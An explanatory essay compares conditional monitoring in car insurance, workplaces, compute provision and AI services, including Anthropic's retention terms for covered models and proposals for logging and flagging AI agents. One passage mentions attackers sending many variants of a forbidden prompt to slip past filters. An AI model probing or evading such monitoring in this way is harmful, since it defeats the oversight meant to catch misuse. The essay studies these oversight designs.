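# Monitoring as a Condition of Access, and What It Teaches About Consent to AI Oversight

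## What it means to make monitoring a condition of access

Conditional monitoring is an arrangement in which a person or organisation must agree to be monitored to get a service or a better price for it. Drivers accept it for cheaper insurance, employees accept it along with a job, and anyone who opens a bank account is subject to a version of it. Since June 2026, some of the strongest AI models have also come with such a condition.

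Suppose a law firm wants to use Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models that the AI company Anthropic sells. Until now the firm has worked under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and the model's answers once it has processed a request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a different default for Fable 5.2 and every other model that the company judges capable enough to need extra safeguards. Customers may use these models only if the provider keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Unless the firm qualifies for an exemption, it must either accept this retention or stay on an older Claude model with ZDR.

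Conditional monitoring requires an offer and someone who can refuse it, at least formally. A speed camera does not qualify, because it photographs anyone who drives past too fast, and drivers get nothing in return for agreeing to it. Neither does a car that sends its owner's trips to a third party without telling her. The formal ability to refuse is worth much more in some cases than in others, which is why the law has tests for when agreement counts as consent.

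### A discount, a condition, a mandate

In the mildest form, people who accept monitoring get a discount. Telematics uses a device, a phone app or the car itself to record how someone drives, usually to set an insurance premium. Nine of the ten largest US car insurers offer it, according to the consumer organisation Consumers' Checkbook, and at most of them it is optional. A driver who signs up typically gets 10 or 15 percent off at once, and a driver whom the insurer judges safe may end up paying 30 or 40 percent less. Someone who declines keeps the same cover at the ordinary premium. Accepting carries some risk, because a few insurers will raise the price if the data suggest dangerous driving.

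A stronger form makes monitoring a condition of one company's service, though customers can still go elsewhere. When Consumers' Checkbook looked at Root Insurance and Metromile, both required every customer to be tracked, so drivers who objected had to use another insurer.

The law firm is in the same position. It can keep using older Claude models or look at a rival. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a system for checking its strongest models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (the headline is overstated, since the 30-day default still stands). That system helps a firm that objects to storage, but it is still monitoring, so it doesn't help a firm that objects to any inspection.

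The far end is a legal mandate, which requires every lawful provider to impose the same terms. US banks must identify their customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government, so a customer who leaves one bank over these requirements will face them again at the next. On 17 November 2026 the US Treasury proposed revising the customer checks, and the bank supervisor FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. A revision like this changes how much checking a bank does, but it doesn't let customers opt out.

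Computing power has recently moved some way towards a mandate. US export controls used to let a data centre give a foreign customer remote use of chips that nobody could have shipped to that customer without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

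A data-centre operator can hardly tell whether this rule affects it without finding out who its largest customers are and who owns them, although the rule doesn't require anyone to agree to be monitored. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to promptly work out what the change means for their customer checks.

These labels describe the terms of an offer, but they may not match the pressure on the person who receives it. A driver on a tight budget who is offered a 40 percent discount may have less real choice than a large company that faces an outright condition but has three suppliers to pick from. A better measure of that pressure is probably how much the person would lose by refusing, compared with how much they can bear to lose.

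The same term can also affect customers very differently. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, because the company already kept their conversations. It affected organisations that had arranged for zero retention, presumably the customers who cared most.

### What the monitoring is for

An insurer can use driving data to sort people by risk, to change how they drive, or to catch misconduct. These purposes rest on different reasoning and need different data, even though one phone app may serve all three at once.

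Most explanations of telematics start with sorting drivers by risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the drivers in a town are careful and each cost their insurer $400 a year in claims, while the other half each cost $1,200. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, $800. Careful drivers have a fair idea that they are careful, so $800 is a bad deal to them, and some cut their cover or leave. If half of the careful drivers leave, the average cost of the remaining drivers rises to about $933. The insurer then has to raise the premium, and more careful drivers leave.

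Economists call this adverse selection. An offer tends to attract the people who cost the most to serve, because they know their own risk and the provider does not. With a few months of data on speed, braking and time of day, the insurer could quote about $400 to one driver and $1,200 to another, even if neither changed how they drove.

Changing behaviour is a response to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost or because nobody can see. Suppose a driver's habit of reading messages at the wheel adds $100 a year to the damage she can expect to cause, and is worth $30 a year to her in convenience. Without insurance she would give it up. If an insurer pays $90 of the $100, her share is only $10, so she carries on.

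Suppose the insurer now starts tracking her phone use while she drives. The US insurer GEICO, for instance, counts handheld calls and active phone use above six miles an hour as distracted driving. If her phone use adds $60 to her premium, the habit costs her $70 in all, which restores part of the cost that insurance had removed and gives her a reason to stop.

Efforts to catch misconduct usually start after something has gone wrong. For example, a driver might tell her insurer that she was stopped at a red light when another car hit her, while her tracking data show she was driving 40 miles an hour. Most insurers reserve the right to use tracking data when they examine a claim, according to a *Consumer Reports* investigation cited by Consumers' Checkbook. The data could also help establish who was at fault or become evidence in a criminal case.

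These purposes require different designs. To sort drivers, an insurer needs to know whose driving it is recording and collect a decent sample, after which it could in principle stop. To change behaviour, it has to tell drivers what counts. Consumers' Checkbook found that many insurers do this badly, leaving terms like "hard braking" undefined. To catch misconduct, an insurer needs a record that lasts until somebody has a reason to look, and the record is just as useful if the driver has forgotten it exists. Someone who accepts tracking for a discount has therefore also agreed, perhaps without thinking about it, to the collection of evidence.

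Anthropic says it retains data to catch misconduct. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and an automated system has to compare many requests to detect the pattern.

Sorting customers also matters here. If a developer offered its strongest model without monitoring, the takers would include both law firms with confidential files and people with something to hide, and the developer would have trouble telling them apart. This looks like adverse selection in insurance, but a bad driver costs the insurer money, while much of the harm from AI misuse may fall on outsiders. The developer therefore has a weaker financial reason to sort its customers well.

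### Questions to ask of any arrangement

Asking the same questions of each case makes such different cases easier to compare. Who watches? What do they record, how long do they keep it, and who may read it? What happens after a flag, meaning a signal that something looks wrong? What happens to someone who refuses?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, require a provider to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before or while serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend these checks to companies that rent out "compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI models. A customer buying above a set amount would have to name its directors and owners and say in general terms what the compute is for. The provider would also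 track how much the customer uses, which it can work out from the chip-hours on the bill without needing to look at the customer's code or data.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts, not only conversation. It might plan and book a holiday, or send email in its user's name. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed three ways of keeping track of agents:

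- identifiers, which show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one;
- real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks an action as it happens;
- activity logs, which investigators can read afterwards.

Developers have an advantage over employers here because they can build an agent that automatically keeps a detailed record of its own activity, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing agents.

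In the table, the compute row describes a proposal, the AI users row describes Anthropic's default terms for its most capable models, and the agents row describes a range of options.

| Arrangement | Who watches | What they record | How long they keep it | Who may read it | What follows from a flag | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telematics | The insurer | Speed, braking, phone use, mileage, time of day, often location | Varies by insurer | The insurer; possibly a court | A smaller discount; at some insurers a higher premium | The discount; at a few insurers, the policy |
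| Workplace monitoring | The employer | Conduct and performance, by many methods | Varies by employer and country | Usually managers | Anything from a talk to dismissal | Possibly the job |
| Compute KYC (Egan and Heim) | The compute provider | Identity, owners, purpose, amount of use | Long enough to help later investigations | The provider; the government in high-risk cases | Closer checks, a report to the government, loss of access | Large-scale computing power |
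| Monitoring of AI users (Anthropic) | Automated systems run by the provider | Prompts and answers | 30 days; longer after a flag or where the law requires | A few approved reviewers | Human review, possibly enforcement | The newest models |
| Monitoring of AI agents (Chan and colleagues) | The company running the agent; the services it uses | The agent's identity, inputs, outputs and tool use | From no storage at all to longer than the agent runs | Depends on the access rules | A pause, human review, a report to authorities | Some services may turn the agent away |

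The column on retention covers a large design choice, which is whether to keep records of what an agent does. A company can check each action as it happens and store nothing. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter that deletes a harmful text message without anyone keeping the chat. Such a check has to recognise the problem immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a usage cap or a ban on certain tools. To detect harm that builds up slowly, a company needs logs, and it may have to keep them well after the agent has stopped running.

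Even when Anthropic retains a conversation, its employees cannot read it by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a controlled process that lets a small group of reviewers open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic opened a different version for public testing in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in this version the customer stores the data, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read it. Alerts go to the customer's security team and contain neither prompts nor answers.

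When monitoring flags an action, the consequences can be mild and reversible. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a suspicious action until the user explicitly approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. They also suggest letting the user request human review of the decision. A worker whose manager acts on a bad reading from monitoring software may not have similar protections.

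AI users have a way to refuse monitoring that the other groups mostly lack. A user who dislikes every provider's terms can switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and then no provider sees the prompts. Employees have no equivalent option. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats misuse of open-weight models as particularly hard to prevent and trace.

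Monitoring often records people other than the one who accepted the terms, a complication the table does not capture. GEICO's app cannot distinguish a passenger's use of the driver's phone from the driver's own, so a passenger can lower the driver's score. When the law firm agrees to 30 days of retention, the retained prompts may contain its clients' secrets. An AI agent with access to an inbox handles messages from people who were never offered the terms and so could not refuse them.

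## Car insurance: who accepts tracking, and how a discount can become a requirement

Car insurance provides unusually good evidence on conditional monitoring, because insurers know both who accepted tracking and who later had accidents. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) analyses the first major tracking programme in US car insurance, which a large insurer offered to new customers.

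### From the sign-up discount to the new premium

The insurer offers to track a new customer's driving just before it shows her any prices. It tells her what counts against her (high mileage, driving at night, high speed and harsh braking) but not how much each would cost her. If she agrees, she gets a discount, on average 4.6 percent, on her first six months, however she drives. A device arrives by mail within a week, and she plugs it into her car. She has until the end of the fifth month to record about 100 to 150 days of driving. The device beeps when it records bad driving, and she can look up her trips online.

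The insurer then turns the record into a single score and uses it to set her renewal price. Tracked drivers got an extra 7 percent off on average, although a bad score could mean a surcharge. Tracking then ends, but the price adjustment carries over into later renewals. This insurer did not use the data to handle claims.

Of the drivers who started monitoring, 27 percent did not finish. Almost all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them their projected discount and let them quit without penalty. Anyone who quit later got the maximum surcharge.

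Phone apps and systems built into cars have since replaced many of these devices. According to the Miami Herald, drivers may now have to keep tracking on for 30 days to six months before a discount takes effect.

### Careful drivers and careful driving

Jin and Vasserman had records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Drivers who completed the tracking filed 0.014 fewer claims each in their first six months than otherwise similar drivers who did not complete it. That is a big difference, since the average driver filed only about 0.05. It may have arisen because careful drivers were more likely to sign up, or because tracking made people drive more carefully.

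To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at claims after the devices were removed. Tracked drivers' claims rose by 0.009 per driver, relative to the trend among untracked drivers. Self-selection can't explain that rise, because it appears in the same people once the device is gone. Changed behaviour therefore accounts for 0.009 of the 0.014 gap, or 64 percent, and self-selection by careful drivers accounts for the rest. The average participant had the device running for only 142 days. Scaling the effect up to a full six months gives the paper's main result, that drivers are about 30 percent safer while monitored.

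The 30 percent figure comes from comparing customers' driving during tracking with their driving afterwards, because they were new customers and the insurer had no earlier claims records for them. If tracking had taught them lasting habits, they would have stayed safer after the device was removed, and the comparison would understate the benefit. Jin and Vasserman checked for such learning and found no clear sign of it, so judging from their data, the improvement seems to have ended when the tracking ended.

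The insurer could still learn a lot about people's ordinary driving from the scores. In the six months after tracking, participants as a group were 22 percent safer than drivers who had never taken part. The fifth of participants with the best scores were 60 percent safer, and the fifth with the worst were 40 percent riskier.

In *Discussion of "Buying Data from Consumers"*, Collard-Wexler (2019) questioned the sample in an earlier version of the paper because it included only drivers who stayed with the insurer during and after tracking, and because it was unclear what to make of the 27 percent who dropped out. The 2021 version still includes only drivers who stayed for 18 months, which excludes 46 percent of the data. However, when Jin and Vasserman included everyone who had started tracking, the estimated effect got larger.

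A more serious limit is that all of these drivers volunteered. People who decline may be less able or less willing to change how they drive, so the paper predicts a smaller effect in the population as a whole. Thirty percent is therefore not a safe estimate of how much compulsory tracking would cut claims.

A randomised experiment supports the finding that people drive differently when tracked. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) used a year-long trial run by an insurer and a major Asian car rental firm, and found that drivers cut back on harsh driving when monitored. This is good for safety but makes it harder for an insurer to sort customers by risk, because it sees them driving more carefully than usual.

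Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, found that participants' daily hard braking fell by an average of 21 percent over six months of tracking, but their mileage did not fall. Younger drivers improved more than older ones, and women more than men. Drivers also tended to improve more when they got negative feedback or had more money at stake.

I would put less weight on braking than on claims, because braking is one of the things an insurer scores.

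Sensor data exist only for drivers who signed up, so there is no untracked group to compare them with. Consumers' Checkbook cites testers at *Consumer Reports* who worried that drivers might roll through stop signs to avoid a penalty for braking hard. Doing so would improve a driver's score while making her driving more dangerous.

### Why most drivers decline

In the three Midwestern states where Jin and Vasserman modelled demand, only about 15 percent of eligible new customers completed the tracking. The researchers estimate that the average driver would need to expect a $93 gain before agreeing to it.

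The discounts were small by comparison. The average customer paid $380 for six months of liability cover, so the sign-up discount was worth about $17 and a 7 percent discount on the next six months about $27, for a first-year saving of roughly $44. The discount continued after that, but the model assumes that people look only a year ahead. If they look further, avoiding tracking must be worth more than $93 to them to explain why so many refuse.

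The $93 is the amount required to explain people's choices in the model after accounting for the money, so it combines privacy concerns with the hassle of the device, the effort of driving carefully and any misunderstanding of the offer. In the same model, the average driver passes up an estimated $284 a year by not switching to another insurer, which has nothing to do with tracking. Drivers that slow to switch may well ignore a $44 discount without giving privacy much thought.

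Better evidence on privacy comes from a change in one insurer's rules. In *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu followed more than 130,000 new customers of a major US insurer between 2012 and 2014. About 30 percent signed up for tracking, which could earn them a permanent discount of up to 25 percent. Partway through, the insurer promised to limit how it used and kept location data. The researchers estimate that this raised sign-ups by about 10 percent. The promise changed neither the device nor the discount, so privacy was probably one reason people had declined.

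In December 2013 the retailer Target announced a large data breach. The insurer's tracked customers then became more likely to drop out, even though Target had no connection to the insurer. Both results rest on comparisons over time, so something else may have contributed. The privacy effect also looks modest, since a 10 percent rise when take-up is near 30 percent adds only about three percentage points. Most of the people who declined before the promise would apparently have declined after it.

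### What happens if the insurer must share its data

In Jin and Vasserman's model, the programme creates a total gain of $13.30 per driver per year, averaged over all drivers in the market. Consumers gain $11.60 and the insurer gains $7.90, while rivals lose $6.20 because the insurer attracts some of their safest customers. If tracking did not change how people drive, the total gain would drop to $4.80, so most of the benefit comes from safer driving and a smaller part from better pricing.

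The insurer keeps a share of the gain from tracking because its rivals can't see a customer's score. If tracking shows that she is 30 percent safer than expected, the insurer can offer her much less than 30 percent off and still keep her. This later profit pays for the sign-up discount that persuaded her to accept tracking.

A rule that forced the insurer to share its scores would let rivals offer her a better price. She would gain at renewal, but the insurer would have less reason to pay new customers to sign up. The table shows the model's results with and without such a rule, when the insurer sets its prices to maximise profit.

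| | Programme as it actually ran | Profit-maximising prices, data kept private | Profit-maximising prices, data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the whole market tracked | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Consumer gain per driver per year, compared with the actual programme | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Sharing reduces tracking from 4.4 to 3.4 percent of the market and halves the consumer gain. But tracking is still slightly more common under the sharing rule than in the actual programme. The case against sharing therefore depends on the insurer adopting the model's much larger sign-up discount. A regulator who doubts the insurer would do this has less reason to worry about the rule.

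The simulation also leaves out rivals' own tracking programmes. That was accurate for the three states until mid-2016, but most large insurers now offer tracking. Jin and Vasserman expect their conclusions to hold despite this change. A later version of the paper keeps the main conclusion, that making data portable between insurers would lead to less monitoring. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise modelled on patents, in which the insurer keeps the data to itself for a short time and then has to share it.

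Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller also studied how private tracking data affect competition, in *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* and a related 2019 article. In the 2019 article, they used insurers' public filings to date the start of each tracking programme. Jin and Vasserman found that, for the insurer they studied, these dates were up to four years too early in some states, largely because the insurer had run trials before the launch. Errors that large would make it hard to tell what changed when tracking began.

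### When silence becomes expensive

So far, drivers who decline tracking have kept their old price. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, warned that this may not last, because of what economists call unravelling. People with good records disclose them to get a better deal, which makes those who stay silent look worse, until they too feel they have to disclose.

Suppose ten drivers have expected costs of $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000. A driver who discloses her record pays her own expected cost. Everyone else pays the average expected cost of the drivers who have not disclosed, which is $550 before anyone discloses.

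If disclosure involves no loss of privacy, the five drivers below $550 disclose immediately. The average for the remaining five is $800, so the $600 and $700 drivers disclose too. The premium then rises to $900, so the $800 driver discloses, and then to $950, so the $900 driver does the same. That leaves only the $1,000 driver, who has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Now suppose each driver values her privacy at $100. She discloses only if her own cost plus $100 is less than the pool's premium.

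| Round | Pool's premium | Drivers who now disclose | Drivers left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $550 | $100, $200, $300, $400 | 6 |
| 2 | $750 | $500, $600 | 4 |
| 3 | $850 | $700 | 3 |
| 4 | $900 | None | 3 |

The process stops with three drivers undisclosed. The $800 driver is exactly indifferent, and the example assumes that she stays put.

Seven of the ten drivers disclosed, but only the first four are better off than at the start. The $700 driver used to pay $550 and keep her privacy. She now pays $700 and has lost privacy she values at $100, so she is $250 worse off. Disclosing was still her best option, because staying in the pool would have cost $850. But with only those options, it is debatable whether she consented freely.

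The drivers as a group pay $5,500 in total premiums both before and after, but they have given up $700 worth of privacy. The example leaves out safer driving, which produced most of the benefit in Jin and Vasserman's model.

Real take-up is 15 to 30 percent, far below the 70 percent in the example, and dislike of tracking alone cannot explain the difference. For only two in ten drivers to disclose in the example, the privacy cost would have to be about $350, or nearly two-thirds of the starting premium. Jin and Vasserman estimate it at $93, only 12 percent of the average annual premium.

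The bigger difference is that the insurer did not raise prices for drivers who declined, so the second round never began. It held back mainly because some state regulators dislike any price increase. Even without that constraint, the insurer in the model would add only 2.7 percent to untracked drivers' premiums, because those drivers could switch to a rival. Real insurers also keep part of the saving. If the pool's premium stays at $550, the privacy cost is the original $100, and the insurer passes on only a third of each driver's saving, only two of the ten drivers disclose.

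An insurer can skip this process by tracking everyone, as Root and Metromile did. Unravelling could then happen between companies. If careful drivers move to insurers that track, the other insurers' average cost per customer rises, and so does the price of avoiding tracking.

The take-up figures are also about a decade old. By one industry estimate, tracked policies made up under 4 percent of the market in 2014. Apps have since removed the need to install a device, which makes tracking easier to accept and may make unravelling more likely. Regulation can prevent unravelling, and the Consumer Federation of America wants states to ensure that nobody has to accept tracking to get car insurance.

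Others think regulators are already too strict. *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, argues that the social benefits of tracking "dramatically outweigh" its costs, including the loss of privacy, InsuranceNewsNet reports. The article criticises California for prohibiting the technology and argues that such rules result in lost lives. The strength of that argument depends on how much tracking would improve the driving of people reluctant to accept it, but the best estimates come from volunteers.

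### General Motors and OnStar

Drivers of General Motors (GM) cars could lose control of their driving records without accepting any insurer's offer. GM installed OnStar, its system for emergency help and navigation, in most cars it made after 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *General Motors Settles With FTC Over Sharing Driver Data* (2025). Enrollment took place at the dealership, where buyers went through a series of screens and chose "I accept" or "I decline", according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint.

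GM also encouraged buyers to join a feature called Smart Driver, often telling them it would help them assess their own driving. The FTC alleged that the enrolment process was misleading and that some people did not know they had joined. According to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*, one screen offered safety and diagnostic alerts, which were a separate feature, but anyone who accepted them also had to join Smart Driver.

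GM collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with each instance of speeding, hard braking and late-night driving. The FTC alleged that GM sold this data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and deny coverage. One customer complained to GM that "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

Ross's *Every day, data collectors learn more about us than we suspect* retells a *New York Times* story about Ken Dahl, a Seattle man who had never caused an accident. When the cost of insuring his Chevrolet Bolt rose 21 percent, he asked around and learned that the data broker LexisNexis had a 258-page report on his driving.

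State attorneys general later alleged that GM had promised not to give insurers the data without drivers' consent. But Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that GM's contracts with the brokers indicated the brokers planned to profit by supplying it to insurers.

A driver who turned down her insurer's tracking programme could therefore still pay a price based on her driving. She got no discount, and if she didn't know she was being tracked, she had no reason to drive more carefully. Secret tracking can sort drivers by risk, but it doesn't encourage the safer driving that produced most of the gain in Jin and Vasserman's model. The privacy policy of the insurer they studied also barred it from sharing data that identified individual customers. Any company that stores people's data, including their conversations with AI, raises similar questions about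 how that data will later be used.

GM discontinued Smart Driver in 2024. The FTC announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025 and made it final in January 2026. The order bans GM from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. After the five-year ban, GM could apparently give the agencies this data again if drivers agree.

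On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 state attorneys general, after a separate $12.75 million agreement with California earlier in the year (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*). The states alleged that GM had illegally sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). The $220 million is about $21 per driver, less than a quarter of the $93 that Jin and Vasserman estimate the average driver would want before agreeing to be tracked.

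## Monitoring at work: effects on effort, honesty and safety

Drivers who decline tracking can usually keep their insurance at the old price. Employees who object to monitoring may have to find another job, so most of them probably put up with it. It is therefore hard to tell which employees would accept monitoring if refusing didn't put their jobs at risk. But workplace studies include people who never volunteered to be monitored, and the insurance studies did not.

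### The average effect

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to record and analyse how employees do their jobs. It ranges from cameras and GPS trackers to software that counts keystrokes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 73 samples with 17,512 people and found that monitored people did slightly better at their assigned tasks than unmonitored ones.

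The team's final version, published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022, covered more studies, with 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, and no longer found any evidence that monitoring improves performance. In both versions, monitoring was associated with more stress, regardless of the form of monitoring.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) separately analyzed 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They had predicted that monitoring would be associated with better performance, but it wasn't.

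| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Employers often monitor employees to stop counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues, but monitored employees did slightly more of it.

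All of these correlations are small. If a company monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of monitored employees were more stressed than the company's typical employee, compared with about 46 percent of unmonitored employees.

The effect on performance also varies a lot around the average. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between studies. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a sixth of the studies would have a correlation above 0.09 and another sixth below −0.11. Monitoring may therefore improve performance for some employers and reduce it for others.

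Whether monitoring causes the stress is less certain. The correlation was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. Almost all the field studies either compared groups that were already monitored to different degrees or surveyed employees about monitoring. Repetitive, tightly managed work, as in many call centres, is easy to monitor and may be stressful anyway, so the job itself could explain part of the link.

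Siegel and colleagues suspect instead that laboratory studies understate the effect on stress. In one study, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Five minutes of monitoring, with no job at stake, is unlikely to cause much stress.

Liu, Zhou and Nian offer a reason why performance might not change on average. They propose that monitoring makes people feel treated as objects, which makes some hostile, and so ruder to colleagues and worse at their jobs, but leads others to work on solving the problem and perform better. An online experiment, a survey and a ten-day diary study supported this account, though the samples were small (96 to 240 people each). Employees who had negotiated their own training or development opportunities showed more of the constructive response.

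Much of this evidence is also old. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, long before employers could have AI review everything their staff did. Monitoring software is now much easier to buy. Amazon Web Services sells thousands of monitoring programs, according to an employment law researcher quoted in Scientific American. In 2025, a US postal worker complained on Reddit of being "tracked down to the second."

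A working paper from the United Nations' International Labour Organization warns that AI monitoring intensifies surveillance, reduces workers' autonomy and poses risks to their mental health, according to People Matters' *AI surveillance at work raising new mental health risks, warns ILO study*. The older findings on stress make this plausible. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to compare AI monitoring with the monitoring workers already had.

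### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring worked much better than average when it targeted theft by restaurant servers. A server might take cash for a drink and then cancel the sale, or move an item off a bill the customer has already paid. Restaurant Guard, a product of the technology company NCR, searches sales records for these tricks and sends managers a weekly report on the servers involved, limited to cases too blatant to explain away.

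*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) analysed about two years of records from 392 restaurants in five chains. The date a restaurant got the monitoring software depended on where the vendor's team happened to be that week, apparently not on how much theft the restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it.

Detected theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, or $2,975 a week, more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft.

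Some of that revenue may be money that servers used to steal without the software detecting it. But average tips also rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 14.8 percent of the bill, which suggests that customers were getting better service. American servers depend on tips, so a server who can no longer steal can recover some of the lost income by selling more and serving customers better. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) also considers whether servers worked harder because the restaurant seemed fairer, or because they thought managers were watching everything more closely.

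Most of the improvement came from existing staff. When Pierce and colleagues followed the same servers over time, theft per hour fell about as much as it did for the restaurant as a whole. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to management, so most of those who left probably quit rather than being fired. Servers with no such record worked about two more hours a week on average, perhaps because managers gave them more shifts.

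### Truck drivers and the electronic log

The servers made up for lost income in a way that suited their employers. Truck drivers had a more dangerous way to do it.

US rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must take 10 hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to cheat. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. The aim was to reduce accidents by reducing the number of exhausted drivers.

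In a 2021 paper, *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small trucking companies with large ones, most of which already used electronic logs and so had little to change. After the mandate, small companies' drivers broke the hours rules much less often. But their accidents did not fall, and inspectors more often caught them driving unsafely, for example by speeding.

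Long-haul drivers are usually paid by the mile, which gives them a reason to speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving 12 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour, but logged only 11 hours. Once a device records her hours, she can drive only 11, and she must average about 65 miles an hour to cover the same distance. She makes up the lost pay by driving faster, which the hours rules don't cover.

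Economists call this a multitasking problem. When an employer measures only one part of a job, the worker may shift effort towards that part or use the other parts to get around the measure. Here regulators also used hours as a proxy for safety, because tired drivers are more likely to crash, but a driver can keep to the hours limit and still drive dangerously.

The mandate may still have done some good. The benefit of more rest may have roughly cancelled out the harm from speeding. If so, stricter speed enforcement alongside the logs might have reduced accidents. Both effects may also have been too small to show up in accident figures, since serious crashes are rare.

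Monitoring output can create a similar danger. If employers track productivity against quotas without giving workers a say, workers may work faster and become more likely to injure themselves, according to Equitable Growth (2024), a research organisation in Washington.

### When monitoring costs goodwill

Many people do more at work than anyone could force them to do, such as staying late to finish something or fixing a problem that nobody would have blamed on them. If monitoring makes them less willing to do this, an effect economists call crowding out, an employer can lose more than it gains.

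*The Hidden Costs of Control*, a 2006 paper by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, demonstrated the effect in a laboratory game. One player, the worker, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to the other player, the employer, who receives double that number. Before the worker decides, the employer can either set a minimum, such as 10 points, or leave her free to choose.

In the experiment, most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum of 10 points. Those who reacted badly mostly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Purely selfish workers would have given nothing if left free and 10 points if forced, so with them the employer would always have gained by imposing the minimum.

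Whether an employer gains from control depends on how many of its workers are selfish. Suppose it has ten workers, and with no minimum the selfish ones give nothing and the willing ones give 25 points each. If the employer sets a minimum of 10, they all give 10. It gains 10 points from each selfish worker and loses 15 from each willing one, so it gains overall only if at least seven of the ten are selfish. With a minimum of 20, it gains 20 from each selfish worker and loses only 5 from each willing one, so three selfish workers are enough. Mild control can therefore be worse for the employer than either strict control or none.

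These numbers are invented, and a minimum is not quite the same as monitoring, but real workforces do seem to be mixed. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how often a fundraising company appeared to check the donations that its call-centre staff reported. Some employees reported more false donations when checks seemed rarer, but many did not. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the researchers distinguish "rational cheaters" from conscience-driven employees, whose sympathy for their employer keeps them honest. Strict monitoring might weaken that sympathy.

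*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* used a field experiment to look for this kind of damage in parts of a job that nobody was checking. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some of the students for mistakes. Monitoring improved work quality only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students much less punctual whether the penalties were mild or harsh. About 10 percent of the students stole, and monitoring did not affect the rate. The researchers think the monitored students were retaliating for being distrusted.

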